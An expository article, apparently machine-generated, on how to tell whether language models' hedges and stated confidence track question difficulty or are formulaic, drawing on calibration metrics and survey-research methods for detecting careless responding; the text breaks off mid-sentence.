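# Formulaic and content-sensitive expressions of uncertainty in language models

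## What makes an expression of doubt formulaic

A large language model's wrong answers usually read as smoothly as its right ones, so users look at how sure the model sounds. Models write "I'm not certain", for example, or put a figure of 90% on an answer. These expressions may depend on how hard the particular question is, or they may be habitual phrases that appear whatever the user asks.

An expression of doubt is any way a model conveys uncertainty. The most familiar kind is the hedge, a word or phrase in ordinary prose that weakens a claim, such as "probably" or "I think". A model can also give a stated confidence, a number or category it supplies when asked how sure it is. It can also withdraw an answer or refuse to give one.

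Words express probability much less precisely than numbers. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson et al., 2025), a review of how people and language models communicate uncertainty, cites studies in which "possible" covered probabilities from 17% to 89%. It also describes how people hedge for reasons that have little to do with the facts, such as to be polite, particularly towards someone of higher status, or to limit the damage to their credibility if they turn out to be wrong. Models learn from text that people wrote with such motives, so a hedge in a model's answer does not necessarily indicate a gap in its knowledge.

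An expression of doubt is formulaic when its presence and strength stay the same regardless of the question and the model's answer, or vary only with surface features, such as the question's length or the presence of a medical term. For example, a model might end every reply with advice to verify the facts. Doubt is content-sensitive when it rises and falls with the question's difficulty or the model's chance of being wrong. The difference is one of degree, and counting hedges is not enough to measure it.

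### Two models with the same hedge rate

Suppose two models answer the same 100 questions. Each gets 70 right and 30 wrong, and each hedges on 30 answers. The two models are equally accurate and, overall, equally cautious.

| | Wrong answers with a hedge | Right answers with a hedge | Hedged answers that are wrong | Unhedged answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 9 of 30 (30%) | 21 of 70 (30%) | 9 of 30 (30%) | 21 of 70 (30%) |
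| Model B | 24 of 30 (80%) | 6 of 70 (9%) | 24 of 30 (80%) | 6 of 70 (9%) |

Model A hedges at the same rate whether it is right or wrong, so its hedges do not indicate whether an answer is correct. A hedge from Model B is a strong warning that the answer may be wrong. The overall hedging rate of 30% does not show this difference.

A hedge rate alone can be useful when it is very low. Ulmer and colleagues cite a March 2025 test by the Columbia Journalism Review in which ChatGPT had to identify news articles from snippets. It answered wrongly 67% of the time and hedged in 7.5% of its responses. Even if all of those hedges were in wrong answers, nearly nine in ten wrong answers had no hedge.

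Item sensitivity is how well a model's expressed doubt separates its wrong answers from its right ones. The simplest measure for hedges is the hedge rate on wrong answers minus the hedge rate on right ones. Model A scores 0 and model B scores 0.71. A model that hedged on all its errors and on nothing else would score 1.

An alternative measure is the phi coefficient, which is the ordinary correlation applied to two yes-or-no variables, here "hedged" and "wrong". For model B, phi is (24 × 64 − 6 × 6) / √(30 × 70 × 30 × 70), or 1500 / 2100, which is again 0.71. The two measures are equal here because B hedges exactly as often as it errs. If B hedged on only six answers, all of them wrong, the difference in rates would be 0.20 and phi would be 0.39, so hedging that is rare but accurate scores higher on phi.

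When stated confidence comes in many grades, the usual measure is the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer carries higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. If a hedge counts as low confidence and no hedge as high, model A has an AUROC of 0.5 and model B has one of 0.86. Only the order of the scores matters, so a model that gives 98% to its right answers and 97% to its wrong ones gets a perfect 1. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses the AUROC because the confidence scores that models report are often badly scaled even where their order is informative.

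Tested models have been much closer to A than to B. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) gave five open-weight models 142 factual questions, each once in full and once with a key detail missing. Raters coded the hedges that the models produced without being asked how sure they were. The models hedged on 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, a difference of about 0.14. The AUROC was 0.56, and the reported percentages imply a phi of roughly 0.18, which indicates some content-sensitivity, but not much. The coding may have missed a little of it, because the raters classed "likely" and "generally" with plain statements.

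*MRI-Eval* is even closer to model A. In this 2026 benchmark on the physics and operation of MRI scanners, hedging in 5,460 free-text responses from four models predicted errors with an AUROC of about 0.50. An AUROC near 0.50 can arise because the hedges fall at random or because they are so rare that nearly all answers tie.

Formulaic doubt can also produce a high score. For example, a third model might hedge whenever a question mentions a medicine. Thirty of the 100 questions do, and the model gets 24 of those wrong, along with 6 of the other 70. Its row in the table is identical to model B's, yet its doubt follows a single surface feature. Comparing the medicine questions only with each other exposes the formula, because the model hedges on all of them, whether its answer is right or wrong. Doubt that isn't formulaic can also score low if it follows population difficulty, the share of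 a reference group that gets an item wrong, while the model's own errors fall on other items. Item sensitivity is therefore strong evidence about whether doubt is formulaic, but it does not define formulaic doubt.

### Why good calibration does not rule out a formula

A common way to judge stated confidence is by its calibration, the agreement between confidence and accuracy on average. Of the answers to which a well-calibrated model gives 80%, about 80% are right. To measure departures from this, an analyst sorts the answers into bins by stated confidence, takes the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving each bin weight in proportion to its size:

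Expected calibration error = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N the number of answers in all.

Suppose another model also gets 70 of the 100 questions right, but says "70%" every time. Its calibration error is zero, because all its answers land in one bin, where mean confidence and accuracy are both 70%. Its AUROC is 0.5, because every comparison between a right answer and a wrong one is a tie. Its expression of doubt is completely formulaic, yet its calibration score is perfect. Because of this case, *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) and *CALIBER* (2026) both warn against relying on calibration error alone.

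The Brier score is harder to satisfy. It is the mean squared gap between confidence and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and lower is better. The constant model scores 0.7 × (0.7 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.7 − 0)², which comes to 0.063 + 0.147 = 0.21. Whether 0.21 is good or bad is impossible to tell from the number itself, but the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 how to split the score into three parts. Siegert (2013), in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, sets out the formulas:

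Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

- Reliability is the mean squared gap between each stated value and the accuracy of the answers that received it. Despite the name, zero is the best result.
- Resolution is the mean squared gap between the accuracy of each such group and the overall accuracy. It is large when different stated values go with different success rates.
- Uncertainty is overall accuracy times one minus overall accuracy. It depends on how many answers are right and has nothing to do with what the model says about them.

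For the constant model, reliability is zero because the stated value matches the accuracy. Resolution is also zero, because there is only one group and its accuracy is the overall accuracy. The whole score is therefore the uncertainty term, 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, which depends only on the mix of right and wrong answers.

Model B does better when a hedge is taken to mean a 20% chance of being right and no hedge a 91% chance, which are the actual success rates. Reliability is then practically zero, resolution is 0.3 × (0.20 − 0.70)² + 0.7 × (0.91 − 0.70)², or about 0.11, and the Brier score falls to 0.10. Resolution divided by uncertainty is 0.51, which is phi squared, so B's hedges account for about half of the variation in whether its answers are right. The same calculation for the five models that Sadi and colleagues tested gives about 3%.

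In practice, models sometimes come close to stating the same confidence for every question. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compared confidence signals from small Qwen2.5 models on 842 questions, of which the models got about 28% right. After rescaling, verbal confidence had a calibration error of 0.037, compared with 0.070 for agreement among repeated samples, a common estimate of a model's intrinsic confidence. But agreement had better resolution, at 0.064 compared with 0.032, and a better Brier score. Verbal confidence looked well calibrated because it stayed near the average success rate. Even its modest resolution may be overstated, because the questions came from sets of very different difficulty, and confidence that varies only between sets can still raise the pooled figure.

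Calibration can also improve without any gain in item sensitivity. Wang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model with a reward that penalised the squared gap between confidence and correctness. Calibration error fell during training, but AUROC did not rise; the model had shifted its answers among a few values it used often. People can do much the same. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) reports an experiment in which 300 novices judged whether images of white blood cells were cancerous. Some of them practised with the unaltered probabilities of an AI classifier, which were cautious for its 94% accuracy because it had learned from human probability judgements. That group later gave less extreme probabilities, and its reliability score improved from about 0.063 to 0.041. Its resolution rose slightly, but the gain was not credibly larger than in the groups that saw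 other displays. Much of the improvement therefore looks like a uniform shift towards caution, which doesn't require knowing which cells are difficult.

AUROC can also be high when confidence ignores the answer being rated. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) simulated 100,000 questions of varying difficulty, with ten answers to each. A rule that always gave the average success rate scored 0.50, as expected. A rule that gave each question's true success rate, whichever answer it was rating, scored 0.83. The second rule's doubt is content-sensitive because it follows the question's difficulty, but it would still assign the same confidence to two contradictory answers to one question.

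### Formulaic doubt and overconfidence

A model is overconfident when it states more confidence on average than its accuracy supports. Its doubt is formulaic when the confidence it expresses does not vary as it should from one question to the next. Four versions of the 100-question example show that either fault can occur without the other.

| Stated confidence | AUROC | Calibration error | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
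|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% on every answer | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| 95% on every answer | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.27 |
| Model B: 20% for hedged answers, 91% for the rest | 0.86 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Model B: 90% for hedged answers, 99% for the rest | 0.86 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.25 |

The model in the last row is badly overconfident. Its average confidence is 96% but its accuracy is 70%, and its Brier score is worse than that of the model that always gives 70%. It still ranks the answers as well as the model in the row above. Anyone with a sample of marked answers could correct its confidence by replacing "90%" with 20% and "99%" with 91%. Remapping doesn't help with the first two rows because each has only one confidence value.

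The same asymmetry appears in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026). Across four models, verbal confidence had a calibration error between 0.16 and 0.27. A standard rescaling, fitted on separate questions, cut this to between 0.005 and 0.032. The rescaling easily removed the overconfidence, but the scores still hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Their AUROC had been between 0.53 and 0.60, and a rescaling that keeps the order of the scores cannot raise it.

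The two faults often occur together. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) asked Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, for a confidence percentage on 1,000 trivia questions. It gave the maximum confidence on 97.7% of them and got 57.2% right, with an AUROC of 0.554. This is close to the second row of the table. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* that scores confined to a narrow range near the top cannot show differences between items.

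A poor Brier score alone does not show which fault a model has. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) computed Brier scores for 15 frontier models and found that several did worse than a calibrated-random baseline despite reasonable accuracy. Such a model might resemble the second row or the fourth, and we would need its resolution or AUROC to tell which.

### Which answers to check

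A reader who has time to verify 30 of the 100 answers will find 24 of the 30 errors by checking the ones model B hedged. Checking the ones model A hedged will find 9, the average for 30 answers picked at random. The reader can use the constant "70%" to estimate roughly how many errors to expect, but not to find them. The overconfident version of B still helps a reader who checks the lowest-scored answers first, but a reader who trusts every answer scored above 85% will check nothing and miss all 30 errors.

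Researchers describe this trade-off in terms of coverage, the share of questions for which the reader has an answer to rely on, and selective risk, the error rate among those answers. Setting aside B's hedged answers lowers coverage to 70% and selective risk from 30% to 9%. Setting aside A's hedged answers also lowers coverage to 70% but leaves selective risk at 30%. For the models that Sadi and colleagues tested, the reported figures imply that setting aside the hedged answers, about 17% of the total, would lower the error rate from 44% to 40%. The remaining answers would still contain three quarters of the errors.

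## How surveys detect answers given without regard to the question

Survey researchers dealt with formulaic answers long before language models existed. Some people tick boxes on a questionnaire without reading the questions, and any single answer they give looks like one from someone who did read them. Psychologists call this careless responding or insufficient effort responding. *Insufficient Effort Responding to Psychological Assessments* (2025), a white paper from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP), treats it as a threat to data quality in many areas of organisational research.

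Careless responding differs from faking because a faker's answers still depend on the questions. A job applicant who exaggerates their diligence has to read each question to know which answer is flattering. An overconfident model can resemble this applicant, while a model whose doubt is formulaic is more like a careless respondent, who answers without reading the questions.

### Satisficing

Tourangeau and Rasinski (1988), in *Cognitive Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement*, described four steps in answering an attitude question. The respondent interprets the question (comprehension), recalls relevant beliefs and feelings (retrieval), combines them into a view (judgement), and picks the closest option (response). Someone asked whether they agree that the council spends too much on roads has to decide what counts as road spending, recall potholes and tax bills, weigh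 them, and choose between options such as "agree" and "strongly agree".

Few people will go through all four steps for a hundred questions in a row. In 1991 the psychologist Jon Krosnick proposed that many respondents satisfice, meaning that they give an answer that is good enough. He took the word from the economist Herbert Simon. In weak satisficing, respondents go through all four steps superficially. They recall one or two considerations, then accept the first option that sounds reasonable or agree with whatever statement the interviewer reads out. In strong satisficing, they skip retrieval and judgement. They might say "don't know", endorse the status quo, give everything in a list the same rating, or choose at random.

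Krosnick predicted that satisficing increases with the difficulty of the task and decreases with the respondent's ability and motivation. Difficulty depends on the question's wording and on how much the respondent has to recall. Motivation depends on whether respondents care about the topic, and it tends to decline over a long questionnaire.

The evidence supports most of this. *Satisficing*, an early test, found more satisficing among respondents with less cognitive sophistication, but no more among those for whom the topic was unimportant. *Heaping at Round Numbers on Financial Questions* gives broader support. It examines heaping, the clustering of answers on a few round numbers, in two studies of questions about money. People rounded more when a question was difficult and when their ability or motivation was low. Those who consulted their financial records rounded less, as one would expect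 if looking up a figure removes the work of recalling it.

The link between satisficing and difficulty complicates tests of whether doubt is content-sensitive. People who satisfice more on hard questions may answer "don't know" to them more often without searching their memory, perhaps because they noticed a long sentence or an unfamiliar word.

### "Don't know" and the middle of the scale

Survey respondents may answer "don't know" to report honestly that they have no opinion, or to get to the next question as quickly as possible. The midpoint of a rating scale is ambiguous in the same way. Someone might choose "neither agree nor disagree" after weighing both sides and finding them equal, because they are unsure, or because they have not thought about it.

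Krosnick and colleagues tested these readings in nine experiments within three household surveys, published in 2002. They offered only some respondents an explicit no-opinion option. If the option mainly attracts people who truly have no opinion, leaving it out should force them to invent answers, and data quality should fall. They measured quality by whether answers were stable over time and whether they changed in response to a deliberate change in the question. Quality did not fall when the option was left out.

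Respondents also chose the "no opinion" option most often under the conditions that satisficing theory predicts. It was more common among less educated respondents, among people who put little effort into answering, and late in the survey. People who answered in secret chose it more often than those who had to answer aloud. Many of the "no opinion" answers therefore probably came from people who could have given a meaningful view.

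This result doesn't transfer directly to factual questions. A person can usually form some opinion about road spending on the spot, but someone who has never learned the capital of Burkina Faso cannot work it out by trying harder. In that case, removing the "don't know" option mostly produces guesses.

### Patterns in the answers

Several detection methods use only the answers. Suppose five people rate eight statements from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). The statements form four pairs, each made up of a statement and its reverse, such as "I enjoy meetings" and "I find meetings tedious". A consistent person's two answers in a pair should add up to about 6.

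| Respondent | Answers | Longest run | Standard deviation | Average distance of pair sums from 6 | Mean answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive | 4 2 5 1 4 1 4 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 2.9 |
| Always 4 | 4 4 4 4 4 4 4 4 | 8 | 0.0 | 2.00 | 4.0 |
| Always 3 | 3 3 3 3 3 3 3 3 | 8 | 0.0 | 0.00 | 3.0 |
| Alternating | 5 1 5 1 5 1 5 1 | 1 | 2.0 | 0.00 | 3.0 |
| Random | 2 5 1 1 4 3 5 4 | 2 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 3.1 |

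Reverse-worded statements help identify a person who answers 4 to everything on a five-point agreement scale, because that person agrees both that meetings are enjoyable and that they are tedious. When half the statements are reversed, opinions cancel out in the mean of the raw answers, so a mean above 3 indicates acquiescence, the tendency to agree with any statement. The method misses a person who always answers 3, because a neutral answer to a statement is consistent with a neutral answer to its reverse. It can also wrongly flag a conscientious reader who overlooks a "not".

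The usual measure of straightlining, or giving the same answer to question after question, is the longest run of identical answers. This measure flags both constant respondents, but it can also flag sincere ones, since a contented employee may have good reason to answer 5 to ten neighbouring questions about job satisfaction. It misses the alternating respondent. *Using Markov Chains to Detect Careless Responding in Survey Research* addresses such patterns by treating the answers as a Markov chain, a sequence in which the chance of each value depends on the value before it. In the alternating row, 1 always follows 5 and 5 always follows 1, so the sequence is completely predictable.

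The standard deviation of a person's answers detects near-constant sequences such as 3 3 4 3 3 4, which have no long runs of the same answer. But it can't distinguish the attentive respondent in the table from the random one, because their standard deviations are nearly equal.

Random answers are easiest to detect by checking paired questions for inconsistency. If a questionnaire has no obvious pairs, researchers find questions whose answers correlate strongly across the whole sample and check whether each person answers them alike. They can also use the even-odd index, which splits each scale into odd- and even-numbered questions, averages each half, and correlates the two sets of averages across scales for one person. A low correlation suggests carelessness. However, someone who answers by a fixed rule can still look consistent, as the alternating row shows.

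A whole sample of careless people can look consistent too. Cronbach's alpha is the standard measure of how consistently people answer the questions in a scale. It reaches its maximum of 1.0 when each respondent repeats a single rating throughout, even if all but one of them choose the same rating. *Survey Satisficing Inflates Reliability and Validity Measures* tested for this effect by randomly assigning university students and paid online respondents to easier or harder survey formats, and found that satisficing, or answering with little effort, inflated measures of both reliability and validity.

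Person-fit statistics compare someone's whole pattern of answers with what a statistical model of the other respondents predicts. On a knowledge test, the simplest version arranges the questions from easiest to hardest and counts Guttman errors, the pairs in which a person gets the easier question wrong and the harder one right. Someone who gets only the two easiest of four questions right has no such errors. Someone who gets only the two hardest right has four, the most that two right answers allow. A more refined version computes the log-likelihood of the answers:

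l = Σ [x_j ln P_j + (1 − x_j) ln(1 − P_j)]

Here x_j is 1 if the answer to question j is right and 0 if it is wrong, and P_j is the predicted chance that a person of this ability gets it right. The analyst standardizes l by subtracting its expected value and dividing by its standard deviation. A strongly negative result means the pattern of answers is improbable. For rating scales, researchers often use the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a person's answers lie from the average pattern, allowing for correlations between questions.

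These statistics work poorly when careless answers are close to average, as a column of 3s usually is. They can also flag an attentive person with unusual knowledge, such as a specialist who has forgotten the basics of other fields. If many respondents are careless, the statistical model is fitted partly to their answers, which then look normal.

### Planted questions and response times

Researchers can also include questions whose proper answer they already know. A bogus item is a statement that nobody who reads it should endorse, such as a claim to be paid by leprechauns. An instructed item is a direction to choose a particular option. On a five-point scale, a person who answers at random has a 20% chance of passing one instructed item and a 0.8% chance of passing three. But a person who ticks "strongly agree" throughout passes every instructed item for which that is the required option,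 so researchers have to vary the required option from one item to the next.

*Attention checks and how to use them* (2023) reviews planted questions as one of the recommended defences against careless answers in web surveys. These questions test attention only where they appear, and some attentive people endorse a bogus item as a joke. Researchers have also planted questions for language models, though their aim is to see whether a model expresses doubt where it should.

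Surveys can also use response times to detect careless answers, which requires no extra questions. A common rule flags anyone who averages less than two seconds per question, on the assumption that nobody can read and answer properly at that speed. The rule misses people who answer at random but slowly, such as someone watching television, and a stricter limit would also flag fast readers.

### Separating scale use from opinion

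Some people read every question but still use the scale habitually, for example by avoiding its ends or favouring the middle. Such a tendency is called a response style when it appears regardless of the question's content. Acquiescence is another example. Excluding these respondents would waste the real opinions that their answers also contain.

Tree models try to separate the two by breaking each answer into a sequence of smaller decisions. On a five-point scale, the respondent first either takes the midpoint, with probability m, or takes a side. A respondent who takes a side agrees with probability a, and then chooses the extreme option with probability e. This gives:

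- P(strongly agree) = (1 − m) × a × e
- P(agree) = (1 − m) × a × (1 − e)
- P(neither) = m
- P(disagree) = (1 − m) × (1 − a) × (1 − e)
- P(strongly disagree) = (1 − m) × (1 − a) × e

Suppose two people lean equally towards agreement, with a = 0.8. One often chooses the midpoint and avoids the extremes, with m = 0.30 and e = 0.25, so their expected answer is 3.5. The other has m = 0.05 and e = 0.75, so their expected answer is 4.0. In the tree model, this difference comes from m and e, but anyone comparing only the averages would conclude that the second person agrees more strongly.

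The separation depends on the assumption that m and e reflect habit, but people with strong views also have a reason to choose extreme options. Using many unrelated questions helps, because a person who gives extreme answers about pensions, pets and parking is probably answering from habit.

### How well the methods agree

Adam Meade and Bartholomew Craig compared the main methods in 2012. In their first study, about 400 undergraduates filled in a long online survey for course credit. The survey contained bogus items and asked the students how diligent they had been. The researchers also computed consistency indices, longest runs, Mahalanobis distances and response times. They then used a statistical method to group students with similar scores on the indices.

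About 10% to 12% of the students appeared careless. Most of them, roughly 9% of the sample, gave inconsistent answers, while about 2% of the sample gave long runs of the same answer. The measures that identified one group were poor at identifying the other, the same weakness that appears in the constant and random rows of the table. Nobody knew for certain which students had been careless, so the 10% to 12% is an estimate that depends on the measures used.

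The second study avoided this problem by planting random answers in simulated data. How well each index worked depended heavily on the characteristics of the data. Meade and Craig recommended combining several methods, including bogus items, consistency indices and outlier statistics. *Dealing with Careless Responding in Survey Data* (Ward and Meade, 2023) gives recommendations for different levels of screening.

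Most studies do much less than this. *Practices in Data-Quality Evaluation* examined 3,298 articles from 2022 on psychology studies that used online questionnaires. It found no check of data quality in 55% of them and only one method of checking in another 24%.

### When 50% does not mean 50%

The survey problem closest to a model's stated confidence is that people asked for probabilities answer 50% far more often than 40% or 60%. Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin argued in 1999 that many of these answers express "fifty-fifty" in the conversational sense of having no idea, rather than an estimate. In later experiments by Bruine de Bruin and colleagues, people answered 50% less often when they saw an explicit scale from 0 to 100%. The scale presumably didn't change what they knew, so some of the 50% answers must have come from the question's format.

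A "50%" of this kind may still be content-sensitive. If a person says it only about events they know nothing about, it distinguishes those events from others quite well. But a decision-maker who uses it in a calculation as a probability of one half will make a mistake.

In 2010, Charles Manski and Francesca Molinari proposed using all of a person's answers to infer how that person rounds. In their data, from a large US survey of older people called the Health and Retirement Study, respondents tended to answer in steps of one percentage point near 0 and 100 and in steps of five elsewhere, with an extra cluster at 50. Manski and Molinari replaced each reported number with an interval whose width depended on the person's rounding habits. A 50 from someone who only ever answers 0, 50 or 100 could stand for anything from 25% to 75%, while a 50 from someone who also gives answers such as 35 and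 62 is much more precise.

The same number can therefore be more or less informative depending on who gives it. Models' stated confidence also clusters at a few round values, so it makes sense to look at all of a model's answers before interpreting any one of them.

### Validity scales in clinical questionnaires

Clinical psychologists have a further reason to check answers, because a patient's diagnosis or a court's decision may depend on them. The Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI) is a long true-or-false questionnaire about symptoms, attitudes and habits. It includes validity scales, which measure how the person approached the questionnaire. Its second edition, the MMPI-2, has 567 questions and several such scales:

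- The Cannot Say score counts the questions that the person left blank or answered both ways.
- VRIN (Variable Response Inconsistency) uses 67 pairs of questions with similar or opposite content and counts the pairs with contradictory answers. Random answering raises it.
- TRIN (True Response Inconsistency) uses 23 pairs with opposite content. Two "true" answers in a pair indicate a habit of saying "true", and two "false" answers indicate the reverse habit.
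- F (Infrequency) counts answers that few people in the general population give.
- L (Lie) counts denials of small faults that nearly everyone has, such as getting angry at times.

Clinicians read the scales in combination. A high F score could come from random answering, severe illness or exaggerated symptoms. If VRIN is also high, random answering is the likely cause, and the clinician should not interpret the rest of the profile. If VRIN and TRIN are both normal, the person evidently read the questions, which leaves illness or exaggeration. Other scales help distinguish between these two, such as one made up of answers that are rare even among psychiatric patients.

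Clinicians check whether the answers depend on the content of the questions before asking whether they are true. This order is also useful outside the clinic, and researchers have begun to build similar screens for the confidence that language models state.

### What carries over to models

Some of these methods work better on language models than on survey respondents. A researcher can ask a model the same question hundreds of times in separate conversations. A person asked twice may remember the first answer and repeat it to seem consistent, but a model in a new conversation has no record of its earlier answer. A researcher can also ask one model thousands of questions, and so estimate its habits far more precisely than a survey respondent's.

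Earlier answers in a conversation can affect a model's later ones, even though a model doesn't get tired as a human respondent does. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, gave five models a questionnaire either in one request or split across twelve. The scores shifted by as much as 1.26 standard deviations in one model. Researchers who want to know whether a model's doubt depends on the question should therefore ask each question in its own conversation.

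Asking each question in a separate conversation also changes what straightlining means. A person who ticks 4 twenty times in a row can copy the answer above, but a model that gives 90% in twenty separate conversations has no earlier answer to copy. The order of the model's answers is arbitrary, so it doesn't matter whether identical answers come in a row. The share of answers that fall on the most common value is a better measure of the habit of repeating one answer.

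Other methods do not carry over to models. The two-second rule is based on how fast people read, while a model's response time depends on hardware, output length and server load. Motivation also has no clear counterpart in models. A researcher can change the instructions or give a model more room to reason, but there is no reason to assume that this works like motivating a student. Krosnick's theory predicts formulaic answers when a task is hard and motivation is low, but models may give answers that look the same for an entirely different reason.

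Person-fit statistics also require caution with models, because they assume that people who can answer hard questions can usually answer easy ones. A model may fail a question that most people find trivial and solve one that few can, so its answers would look improbable by human norms even if it had processed every question fully. Other models make a fairer reference group, although they may share the same mistakes.

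The methods that transfer best from surveys of people to language models compare answers to questions with a known logical relation. If a model agrees with a statement and also with its opposite, at least one answer is wrong, whatever went on inside the model. But as with people, the error might come from a habit of agreeing or from a misread negation.

### How models fill in questionnaires

Early studies of models as survey respondents found large effects of format. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues reported in 2023 that models' answers depended strongly on the order and labelling of the options. When they adjusted for these effects, the answers moved towards an equal share for every option, which suggests that much of the apparent opinion came from the layout. In a study first released the same year, Tjuatja and colleagues looked for five response biases seen in people, including acquiescence.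 The models reacted to changes in wording, but not in a consistent, human-like way.

Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested for acquiescence with far more data than the earlier study. That study's acquiescence test used only 176 questions, with phrases such as "wouldn't you agree", to which a "yes" or a "no" can be ambiguous. Braun notes that the effect in people is estimated at around 10%. He gave five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, classification tasks based on legal texts. He asked each question as a choice between two options, as a plain yes-or-no question, and in versions that began "Do you agree", "Don't you agree" and "Do you disagree".

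In English, the models answered "no" in the plain yes-or-no version between 31% and 203% more often than they chose the matching option in the two-option version. "No" was also more common than that option in the "disagree" version for four of the five models. Braun concluded that the models lean towards the word "no" regardless of what it means. He found no clear pattern in German or Polish.

Comparing his counts for the "agree" and "disagree" versions, as surveys do with reverse-worded statements, supports a different conclusion. A consistent respondent says "no" to exactly one of the two, so each model should have given 3,394 "no" answers across the two versions of the 3,394 English questions.

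| Model | "Yes" to "Do you agree" | "Yes" to "Do you disagree" | "No" answers in total (3,394 expected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67% | 59% | 2,505 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 42% | 78% | 2,712 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75% | 53% | 2,442 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38% | 92% | 2,374 |
| GPT-4o | 42% | 57% | 3,453 |

Four of the five models gave too many "yes" answers, and GPT-4o was close to balance. Llama 3.3 70B agreed with 38% of the statements and disagreed with 92%, so it must have done both for at least 30%. The apparent lean towards "no" arises because Braun treated the two-option version as neutral. In that version, the option that later became "yes" always came first, so a preference for the first option would also produce the drop he observed. Misread negation could explain some of the extra "yes" answers. Whichever explanation is right, the wording greatly affected the answers of models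 current in 2024.

The 2026 audit by Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė covers newer models and compares them with real people. The human data came from 263 Lithuanian employees who answered 68 questions about their work, engagement and attitudes to change. Each of 37 models received short profiles of 100 of these employees, listing facts such as age, position and sector, and was asked to answer as each person would. On a balanced index of the kind used with reverse-worded statements, the models were slightly more acquiescent than the humans, by an average of 0.24 human standard deviations. The difference ranged from −0.54 for Claude Sonnet 5 to +1.26 for Nova 2 Lite, so the average describes few of the models well.

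The models differed from people more in how much of the scale they used. They chose the end points 22 percentage points less often than people did, and the midpoint 17 points more often. Their answers within one questionnaire had a standard deviation of 0.79 scale points, compared with 1.19 for people. In pilot runs, several models had kept to the middle of the scale until the researchers told them to use the full range.

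Answers to the reverse-worded questions moved in the opposite direction to the others, as they should, in all 31 models checked for this. Changing a profile from manager to non-manager or back shifted the answers by 0.49 of a human standard deviation, close to the real difference of 0.46 between the groups. Changing the gender shifted them by only 0.06, and the human sample showed no gender difference. The models were thus sensitive to content but also had a marked response style.

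Stability over time doesn't distinguish a settled opinion from a fixed habit, because both would be equally repeatable. When the researchers repeated the questionnaire 20 times, the median model had a reliability of 0.87, higher than the published human value of 0.78. Changing the questionnaire's language from Lithuanian to English was more revealing. It moved the average answer to a question by 0.26 points, about five times as much as repeating the questionnaire did, although translation can also change what a question means.

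The range may also be narrow because a model that knows only a stranger's age, job and sector has little to go on, and the best single guess about a stranger is usually near the average. A follow-up study, *Probable but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026), included 14 decision models, a new type of language model that returns a probability for every point on the scale instead of writing an answer. Averaged over respondents, these probabilities came much closer to the spread of human answers than the same models' rounded answers did. Part of the spread was therefore missing because the researchers had reduced each set of probabilities to one number.

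The profiles contained very little information about how a person would answer. The researchers fitted a regression on the same facts to 163 real employees, and it predicted individual answers only 1.0% better than the overall answer frequencies of other respondents. Middling answers were therefore partly justified. But all 14 decision models predicted individual answers worse than those frequencies did, mainly because the models' average answers differed from the human averages. A lack of information about each person cannot explain that difference, since the frequencies contain no such information either.

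## What the doubt should track

Survey methods can show that a respondent's answers don't depend on the questions. To test whether a model's doubt is well placed, researchers also need a standard for how much doubt each answer deserves. They use three: whether the answer is right, how strongly the model favors it over other answers, and how hard the question is for others. These standards usually agree, because hard questions tend to draw varied and wrong answers. When they disagree, the same hedge can be appropriate by one standard and inappropriate by another.

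### Whether the answer is right

Programs grade numerical and multiple-choice answers by exact match. For free text, they search the response for an accepted answer, or a second language model checks whether the response means the same as the reference answer.

Grading errors can make doubt look more formulaic than it is, because they turn confident right answers into apparent mistakes. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) describes a grading program that kept only the last sentence of each response. It marked one response wrong because the first sentence called George Rankin a politician and the second only described his time in parliament. Grading whole responses raised the pilot score of Gemma 3 12B from 12% to 28%. Answer keys can also be incomplete. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*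 (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025) mentions one that lists only "physics" for Daniel Bernoulli, who was also a mathematician.

Even an accurate grade covers only one attempt. If a model has a 60% chance of answering a question correctly, it should express the same doubt whether this attempt succeeds or fails. Doubt that tracked the chance of error perfectly would therefore still not achieve a perfect AUROC.

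### How settled the model is

Intrinsic confidence is an estimate of how strongly a model favors an answer. Researchers usually compute it by asking the same question many times, with some randomness in the model's choice of words, and taking the share of samples that give that answer. If 40 of 50 samples give option B, intrinsic confidence in B is 80%. Studies of faithfulness compare a model's hedges with this estimate, whether or not the answer is right.

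Semantic entropy uses the whole spread of answers. It groups the samples by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer, and then computes

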